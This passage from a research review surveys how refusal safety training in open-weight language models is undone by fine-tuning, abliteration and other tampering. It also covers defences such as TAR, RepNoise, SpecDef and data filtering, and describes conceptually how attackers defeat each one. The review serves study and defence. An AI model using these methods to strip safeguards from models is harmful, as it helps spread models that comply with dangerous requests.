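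Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models' predictions at each point in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence was high for the first few tokens (words or parts of words) and much lower after that, so past the opening, the trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

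Qi and colleagues blame the training material. The people who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples contain no late refusals. Reinforcement learning has the same gap because it scores the model's own replies. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training rarely has one to penalise.

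Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. A model learns little from a word it already predicts well. After "I cannot", the base model can predict much of the rest of the refusal, so the later words have little effect on the weights. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later word a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions at that point to the weights is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. The training signal from these words therefore shrinks to zero as ε does.

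Real text is less predictable than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening in the two Llama models they measured, but they treat values around 0.5 as high because ordinary prose can make the same point in many ways. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C, which rules out nothing. The proof gives a good reason to expect training to concentrate on the opening, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason: early words affect every later prediction, so they receive training signal from the whole reply, while a late word contributes only its own signal.

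Fine-tuning quickly undoes a safeguard that depends on the first few words of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. After six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions had changed most for the first few tokens.

Developers can make refusal training affect more of the reply than its opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured 2.7 times as much suppression of unsafe words well into the reply, which suggests that shallowness comes at least partly from the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, although it relies on Qi and colleagues' 2024 result. Deeper training should help against tricks that get a model past its opening words, but it may not survive further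 changes to the weights.

### Why harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about insurance may remove its refusals without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples does. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), later studies found severe damage from as few as 100 harmless examples. Screening the training data for toxic content can't prevent this, because the data contains none.

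*DataShield* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's perception of harm intact but makes the model more compliant in general. This matches what Zhao and colleagues saw after harmful fine-tuning. It also makes sense because nearly every example in such datasets is presumably a request followed by a helpful answer.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a broader explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat training as data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They prove that if a model is trained on one large and one small dataset, and then briefly on something else, its fit to each original dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size.

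They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The pretraining data is the stiff spring, which barely stretches when someone pulls on the pair, and the safety data is the soft one, which stretches a lot. If a developer used 10,000 times as much text for pretraining as for safety training, a small disturbance would damage the effect of the safety training about 10,000 times as much as the effect of the pretraining.

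In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that this elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites their finding that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones. If refusals work the same way, a developer who adds more of the usual safety training will gain little durability.

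Elasticity is the best theoretical support here for the view that the limit is general, but it doesn't establish it. The theorem relies on an idealised model of compression and on assumptions about how the data is distributed. It also ties fragility to the small size of the safety dataset, so a safeguard built into pretraining might resist later changes as other pretrained behaviour does. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions both brittle safety training and the original model's resistance to it as possible causes, and both may well contribute.

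*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier attempts in which freezing the weights that matter for safety, and training only the rest, did not keep the models safe. It also cites work showing that small random changes to the weights leave safety intact, while fine-tuning moves a model out of the safe region.

### How often modified models comply

Laboratory edits may work better than the edits in the variants people download. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and 5 unmodified ones on 50 prompts. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Lin and colleagues' larger test had similar results.

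GPT-5 classified the replies. In a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7 percent of the time, so scoring errors can't explain the gap. But the comparison is uneven, because most of the 20 variants did not descend from the 5 originals. One original, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39 percent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 percent.

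The choice of prompts matters more, because some ask for phishing scripts or drug recipes while others ask for material that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty. The 80 percent figure therefore combines safety refusals with political censorship. Compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions is the better measure of lost safeguards, and it rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. Compliance rose least on prompts for prejudiced content, which Sokhansanj suggests the people who modify models may care less about unlocking.

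Model size had no clear effect on compliance. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion parameters and outranked several larger ones. But twenty models made by different methods are too few to rule out a moderate effect. None of them was smaller than about 14 billion parameters, so the test leaves out the small models that make up much of 10a Labs' count.

### What removal costs

Arditi and colleagues gave models standard tests before and after removing the refusal direction, to see whether the removal damaged the models' general ability. The table shows the scores for the largest model in each family.

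| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after | School mathematics (GSM8K), before and after | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7, 51.8 | 32.0, 31.3 | 47.1, 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9, 73.5 | 65.0, 65.5 | 55.4, 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0, 63.1 | 53.0, 54.5 | 52.8, 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9, 79.8 | 91.2, 90.8 | 61.8, 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2, 76.5 | 75.5, 76.3 | 56.4, 55.0 |

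Removing refusals hardly changed the models' scores on knowledge and mathematics, but every model did worse on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Some of the drop may therefore come from the missing refusals rather than from a general decline.

Some of the damage also comes from imprecise removal. Wollschläger and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to find and erase the refusal direction in seven other models, and TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 5.6 points. With directions from their own search, the average loss was 3.1 points. They also found that in many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most of the directions the older method proposed had side effects too large for the removal to count as a success. Because a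 better method reduces the damage, developers can't rely on it to deter people from removing refusals.

The variants that people share also seem to work reasonably well. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6 percent of the modified models' replies were nonsense and another 0.6 percent were errors, while the unmodified models produced no errors. Coherence is a minimal standard, however, because a fluent reply can still be useless to someone who wants to carry out an attack.

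Removing refusals does not give a model any new skill, so how dangerous a variant is depends mainly on what the original model could already do. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. A weak model without refusals may give a confident but wrong answer to a dangerous question, and a compliance test will still count it as a safeguard failure.

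## Training models to resist modification

Ordinary refusal training fails because a small change to the weights restores what the model had already learned. Researchers have developed training methods meant to make that change harder, and several reported safeguards that held through hundreds or thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Most of these safeguards failed when other researchers tested them, some after only a few repeats of the developers' own tests.

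### Durability as a least cost

Call the released weights θ, and let A be the set of all modifications that anyone could make to them. Each modification a has a cost and produces a new model, a(θ). H measures how well a model performs harmful tasks, and U measures its general usefulness. The durability of the safeguard is then

D(θ) = min { cost(a) : a ∈ A, H(a(θ)) ≥ φ and U(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ)·U(θ) }.

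D is the minimum amount of resources needed to modify the model so that its harmful performance reaches a threshold φ while it loses no more than a fraction δ of its usefulness. If δ is 0.1, an attack that removes every refusal but halves the model's usefulness does not count as a success.

Testers can try only some of the possible modifications, so they may miss the cheapest one that breaks a safeguard. If durability is the cost of that cheapest modification, their tests can give only an upper bound on it. If testers break a safeguard for $50, its durability is at most $50. If 26 attacks fail, a 27th might still succeed for $5.

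A developer can avoid this problem by making narrower claims. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares safeguards to household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and it does not cover explosives.

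D also has a ceiling, since it cannot exceed the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which a defence should maximise the minimum number of training steps an attacker needs to push harmfulness past a threshold. It adds three requirements: the model should remain as helpful as before, the protection should extend to harmful examples the developer did not train on, and other people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The definition covers only fine-tuning and does not require the attacked model to remain useful.

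Training steps are also an awkward measure of the resources an attack requires. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear whether attackers would have trouble getting the training data. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, and combines the results into a single score. This shows more fully how a safeguard fails, but it still covers only the attacks the tester runs.

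### Training against simulated attacks

In tampering attack resistance (TAR), a developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the attacks work less well. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses knowledge of a hazardous subject. They then repeat a cycle:

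1. They attack a copy of the model with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. This is the inner loop.
2. They measure how much harmful ability the attacked copy has recovered.
3. They measure how well the unattacked model still handles ordinary text.
4. They adjust the unattacked model's weights so that the same attack would recover less, while ordinary ability stays the same. Each adjustment is one step of the outer loop, which ran for 750 steps in the experiments on hazardous knowledge.

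Mathematically, they look for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ).

L_TR penalizes harmful ability in the attacked copy, and E is the average of that penalty over the simulated attacks. L_retain penalizes the loss of ordinary ability, and it grows when the model predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

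The outer loop depends on how a change to the original weights would affect the model after 64 further steps of training. Calculating this exactly may be infeasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the correction that would help the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

The choice of penalty made a large difference. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then the attack recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy's predictions about hazardous text stayed close to random guesses. By the end of this training, the simulated attacks failed at every step.

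The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous material but do not ask for the material itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the results.

| Subject | Score with no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best older method after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
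|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible but lowered the general knowledge score by 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against a common lightweight form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of weights, and against some training speeds that were not used in the inner loop.

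The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the defended model, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's reputation therefore rests mainly on suppressing knowledge of particular subjects, which is a different task from preserving refusals.

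### Disrupting harmful representations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues approached the problem from inside the network. If safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful text intact, an attacker only has to reconnect them to the output. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the representations. It trains the model to minimise

L = L_stability + α·L_noise − β·L_ascent.

L_stability is the model's error on harmless text, so minimising it preserves ordinary ability. L_ascent is its error on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. L_noise measures how far the internal activity on harmful text differs from random noise, and training reduces this difference layer by layer. α and β set the strength of the last two parts.

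The noise term is included because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its earlier layers still process harmful requests normally. Fine-tuning can then quickly restore the harmful answers, since only the last part of the processing is missing. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of a noise term as a change of aim, from keeping a model's output safe to removing the information that an attacker could recover.

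Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three training speeds and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.47 to 0.74 afterward. With their defense, RepNoise, the model scored only 0.08 to 0.13 after fine-tuning.

The same experiment included a model with extra safety training on 10,000 unsafe questions and refusals. After the attacks it scored 0.74 to 0.76, no better than the ordinary model. This is evidence that developers can't make safeguards durable just by doing more of the usual training.

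In a method called circuit breakers, or representation rerouting, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on a harmful request points at right angles to its original direction, which keeps the model from continuing to a harmful answer. The method works well against jailbreaks, but fine-tuning undoes it. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had circuit breakers, 84.8 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded, a higher rate than for the model with ordinary refusal training.

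### Spreading refusal through the whole reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. To address this, they wrote training examples in which the reply starts as a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. These examples give a model practice in stopping partway, which ordinary training material does not provide.

An attacker can still fine-tune the model on complete harmful answers, which teach it to continue where the developer taught it to stop. The attacker has more training to undo but needs no new method. Outside testers have mostly studied TAR, RepNoise and similar defences, so the extra work is hard to estimate.

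### Slowing down harmful retraining

A developer could also accept that harmful retraining is possible and try to make it very slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea mathematically, proposes a defence and then proves that a skilled attacker can undo it.

At each step of training, the algorithm measures how the model's error changes with its weights, then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If the error curves sharply, a large step overshoots the low point and increases the error, so the steps have to be small. The usual measure of the sharpest curvature is a number called L, and the largest safe step is about 1/L. In the formulas that Rosati and colleagues use, the number of steps grows with L² in the general case and with √L in the best case, so making L 100 times larger would multiply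 the number of steps by between 10 and 10,000.

The formulas also include the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, but a developer can do little to increase it, because a pretrained model already has most of what it needs for a new task. Trapping the attacker's training in a poor local minimum is not practical either, because such minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

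Their defence, SpecDef, makes the network far more sensitive to changes in some of its weights. In a few layers, it takes the largest singular values, which are the factors by which a layer stretches its input, and multiplies them by a large number α. It also adds a layer next to each of these that shrinks the signal by the same amount, so the model's answers stay the same. Training steps of normal size then make the model produce nonsense, and steps small enough to avoid this are ineffective because of the computer's limited precision.

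With the defence's α parameter set to 10,000, every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning ruined the model instead. The defence itself hardly changed general ability, even at much larger values of α, and it takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. However, if α is too small, the defence can make harmful training faster, because the steeper loss surface also gives the training algorithm a stronger signal.

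Unlike a test, this mathematics gives a lower bound on the work needed to retrain the model, but the bound applies only to people who use standard training methods and do not try to undo the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that anyone else can get round it. An attacker can reduce the defended model's largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger. If M is one million, the value falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in a model three times the size.

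The size of the model the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. If the developer squares M, from a million to a trillion, the attacker needs a model about twice as large to reach the same result. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about networks and data, the only way to raise the curvature without limit is through the weight matrices. The weakness therefore affects every defence that relies on raising curvature, not just SpecDef. When restoring biology knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers could demonstrate the attack on only one layer because they lacked computing power.

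The proven limit applies only to methods that slow training down, and the paper leaves open whether another kind of defence could do better. SpecDef could still stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's refusals when fine-tuning it for a purpose such as customer service.

### Repeating the developers' own tests

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Much of the evidence for this gap comes from studies like that of Qi and colleagues, who re-examined the defences RepNoise and TAR in 2025.

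They first tested RepNoise with the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the attacker's training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original test had kept the examples in a fixed order, so every repeat would have given the same favourable result.

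TAR failed similarly. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that its developers had reported as wholly or largely unsuccessful, running each five times. The best run of each attack scored above 60 percent on the biosecurity questions, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' published figures were within the range of the new results, so there is no reason to doubt their honesty. But they had measured only one run of each attack, and results vary widely between runs, so an attacker can keep trying until one works.

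Qi and colleagues also switched to a widely used training program, which made the attacks more consistent. They found that 75.3 percent of the questions in RepNoise's harmfulness test also appeared in the defence's training data, so the test was a poor measure of how the defence would handle new questions.

An early version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. It scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions in their standard form, but more than 45 percent when the researchers presented the same questions as a normal chat and read the full answers. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology, and it answered some harmful requests that the original model had refused.

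RepNoise and TAR apparently hid harmful knowledge rather than erasing it, since harmless training brought much of it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biosecurity knowledge also returned after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen because it was unrelated to the hazardous material. Much of TAR's protection seems to have come from unstable training, in which the attacker's first steps changed the model so abruptly that they damaged it. The knowledge returned when training remained stable.

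The way TAR's results were reported was also a problem. Its developers averaged over a set that then contained 28 attacks, 20 of which were versions of the same method on the same data. The lightweight form of fine-tuning that broke the defence accounted for only two of the 28, so it barely affected the average. Durability should be judged by the most effective attack, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

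In 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared their new defence with ten older ones. They counted the training steps a model needed to score 60 percent on the biosecurity questions, and repeated the test at five training speeds.

| Defence | Steps at the speed most favourable to the defence | Steps at the speed least favourable to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 30 |
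| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the speed most favourable to the defences would have concluded that TAR and RepNoise worked. Rosati and colleagues had an interest in making older defences look weak, but Rosati's own group had invented RepNoise, and the results agree with those of Qi and colleagues. At the speed least favourable to the defences, TAR made the attacker's work about six times longer, but 66 steps is still very little training.

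### TamperBench

Most researchers choose their own attacks and measures to test their defences, which makes the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two used harmless data to imitate accidental tampering, six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it was running.

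For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings, or 7,560 trials in all. They kept the most harmful result where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. This closely follows the definition of durability, with δ set at 0.1, except that they looked for the greatest harm rather than the lowest cost. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

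Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90, regardless of which company made the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of these models, had scored 0.64 before any tampering, far above its base model. Developers' choices affect how a model behaves on release, but the differences nearly vanished after tampering. This suggests that too little effort is not the main reason safeguards fail, since models with more safety training should then have done better.

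Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, released by the inventors of those defences. Only TAR lowered the worst score noticeably, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Most questions in this test have ten options, so 0.18 is not far above guessing, and few developers would release a model with that much damage.

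The low score also makes the harmfulness result harder to interpret. The limit of a tenth was relative to the ability each model had left, and TAR was already weak before the attack. The attacked model's harmful answers may have been specific and convincing without being correct.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Another two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to less than 0.1, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two. In a smaller experiment, two larger models without special defences, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

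The defences did better against weak attacks. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps with very little harmful data, and tuned the defences to resist it, one defence lowered the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. These results suggest that current methods can reduce accidental damage, but not reliably. Against the full attack, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82.

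### Attacks without retraining

TAR and similar defences are designed to stop attackers who retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested attacks that involve no retraining on TAR and SEAM, a defence that ties harmful and harmless learning together so that harmful fine-tuning wrecks the model's general ability. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests that the defended models answered from below 10 percent in nearly every test to between 16 and 96 percent.

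TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM. On one set of questions, abliteration raised compliance from 5 to 26 percent in a model with TAR and from 2 to 73 percent in one with SEAM, while the undefended model reached 85 percent. Harmful training triggers SEAM's trap, but abliteration doesn't involve such training, so the trap had little effect. Kuo and colleagues added simulated abliteration to the defences' training, which lowered the attacks' success by 10 to 20 percent but did not stop them.

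Fine-tuning is only one part of A in the definition, so a defence may make fine-tuning harder while leaving an easier part open. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same argument about people who run models on their own machines, since they can often manipulate a model's prompts or internal activity much more easily than they can retrain it.

### Sharing the cost of removal

So far the cost of removal has been a cost to one attacker. But an uncensored variant is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose that removing a safeguard costs $10,000 and that 200,000 people download the result. Each download then carries 5 cents of the cost:

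$10,000 ÷ 200,000 = $0.05.

A defence that makes removing the safeguards 100 times more expensive would raise the cost from $10,000 to $1 million, or $5 for each of 200,000 downloads. Five dollars is still much less than most people would pay for a graphics card to run the model.

These figures are invented, but real ones can be lower. Anthropic estimated a cost of about $1,200 for an experienced team working on GLM-5.3. Over the same number of downloads, that is less than a cent per download.

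Because people can share a modified model, a defence has to stop the most capable person willing to publish one, not just the average user. If removing the safeguards were too hard for 99.9 percent of 200,000 users, 200 could still do it, and only one of them would need to publish the result.

The cost per download can understate a defence's strength, though, because someone must first pay the full cost of removing the safeguards. A hobbyist may spend $1,200 on a model to give away, but few would spend $1 million. A company that sells access could recover a larger sum from its customers, and a government might not need to recover it. A defence can therefore work even if removal costs little per user, as long as the total cost exceeds what anyone willing to share the result would spend. The defences that outside testers have examined cost far less than that to defeat.

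Hossain and colleagues had to search through many settings to find the most damaging attack on each model, but once someone publishes a working method, others can skip that search. The free tool that appeared in November 2025 automated the removal of ordinary refusal training. If a new defence became common, somebody would probably automate its removal too, and later attempts would take less effort than testers measured on the first.

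Sharing a modified model doesn't reduce the damage done to it. If removing a safeguard reduces a model's ability by a fifth, all 200,000 people who download the variant get the weaker model. A defence that reliably ruined the model when someone removed its refusals would therefore remain much more effective after a variant was shared than one that only made removal more expensive. SEAM was an attempt at this, but it protects against only one way of removing refusals.

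## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous material, while circuit breakers, RepNoise and TAR are meant to make that material hard to reach after the model has learned it.

Removing refusals from an ordinary model exposes answers it already had, but a model trained on filtered data can only guess. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then asked the models common health questions. The models replied but almost never used medical terms correctly. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

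If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, someone who wants accurate answers has to train it on hazardous text about the missing subject. Removing refusals doesn't require such text, because training on even harmless examples can weaken them.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. Their filter has two stages:

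1. A program searches each document for terms on a list of biological keywords. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, as about 92 percent of the pretraining documents did.
2. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it judges hazardous.

The filter's second stage used about 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model, and the whole filter ran in a day and a half on 80 processors.

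O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more keywords, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Much of that text was harmless, but the researchers preferred losing it to missing hazardous text.

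The researchers tested the models with the same biosecurity questions that other researchers had used to test TAR. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on these questions, far above chance, so they made two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and never showed the model the options together. Instead, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

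The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version that didn't show the answer options. On the 868 questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breakers suppressed the answers slightly better. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

The main result was that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the circuit breakers, much as harmless training had weakened RepNoise and TAR, but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The models had no refusal training, so refusals can't explain their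 low scores.

To save money, however, the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 percent on the standard biosecurity questions. The filter therefore only had to keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model much weaker than current open-weight releases.

### Why filtering did less in gpt-oss

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of a far larger model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half.

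They checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two perform similarly on general tests. After the researchers trained the refusals out of both, the models also performed similarly on biology, where gpt-oss-120b should have done worse if the cut had worked.

The most likely reason is that halving the number of relevant documents is weak filtering. A fact that appears in fifty documents still appears in about twenty-five, and a large model can learn it from those. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. Some of OpenAI's biology tests also reward general laboratory skill, such as finding mistakes in a protocol, which a model can learn from harmless science.

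The comparison is also a poor test of OpenAI's hazard filters. If o4-mini's training data went through the same filters, they would affect both models equally, and the comparison would not reveal their effect. Wallace and colleagues find it encouraging that training gpt-oss on more biology may bring an attacker few quick gains.

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories also do some basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements and found that none explained precisely what the developers removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about model cards. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a weak result is due to a flaw in filtering itself or to developers putting too little effort into it.

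### Filtering for attitudes

Filtering has worked less well when developers use it to change how a model behaves. Maini et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2025), both discussed by O'Brien et al., trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien et al. also tested Maini et al.'s models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm.

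They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. How a particular virus spreads is a precise fact that comes from a small set of documents. A model needs no special facts to be abusive, because insults are mostly made of common words, which it can combine without having read many insults.

Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why filtering can make safety training harder. A model has to recognise toxic language before it can avoid it, but it will have seen most of the same words in innocent contexts. Medical text is easier to recognise, because a model that has read almost none of it only has to learn to refuse when the vocabulary is unfamiliar.

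They tested this by training models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model whose training data had been filtered to remove individual medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. When whole documents had been removed instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but how well the combination works depends on the filtering method.

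### Teaching the model what it missed

Although the *Deep Ignorance* models outlasted every rival defence, O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text.

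That condition may be the real safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of the public biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity tests spent over $200,000 on their questions and datasets, although these contain only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Real hazardous material would probably be harder to collect, and the collector would need expertise to tell good information from bad. Filtering thus shifts most of the expense of an attack from computing to data. But as with any uncensored variant, once one person has paid for the work and released the resulting model, others can use it without repeating the work.

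Filtering gives little protection when the data left out is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and help biologists predict how proteins behave. Filtering is the usual safeguard for biological models, which developers typically release with open weights. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi, among others), and ESM3-open's left out a large set of viral proteins.

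Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and almost as well on others. Retraining then restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not need to spend much on data. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

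Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage over the unfiltered one can disappear or reverse, so missing information alone does not guarantee slow retraining. They say this limits what a developer can certify but does not make filtering useless. Their result also concerns only the speed of retraining. The attacker still needs text on the missing subject, and getting it was the hard part of the attack.

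### Larger models and better filters

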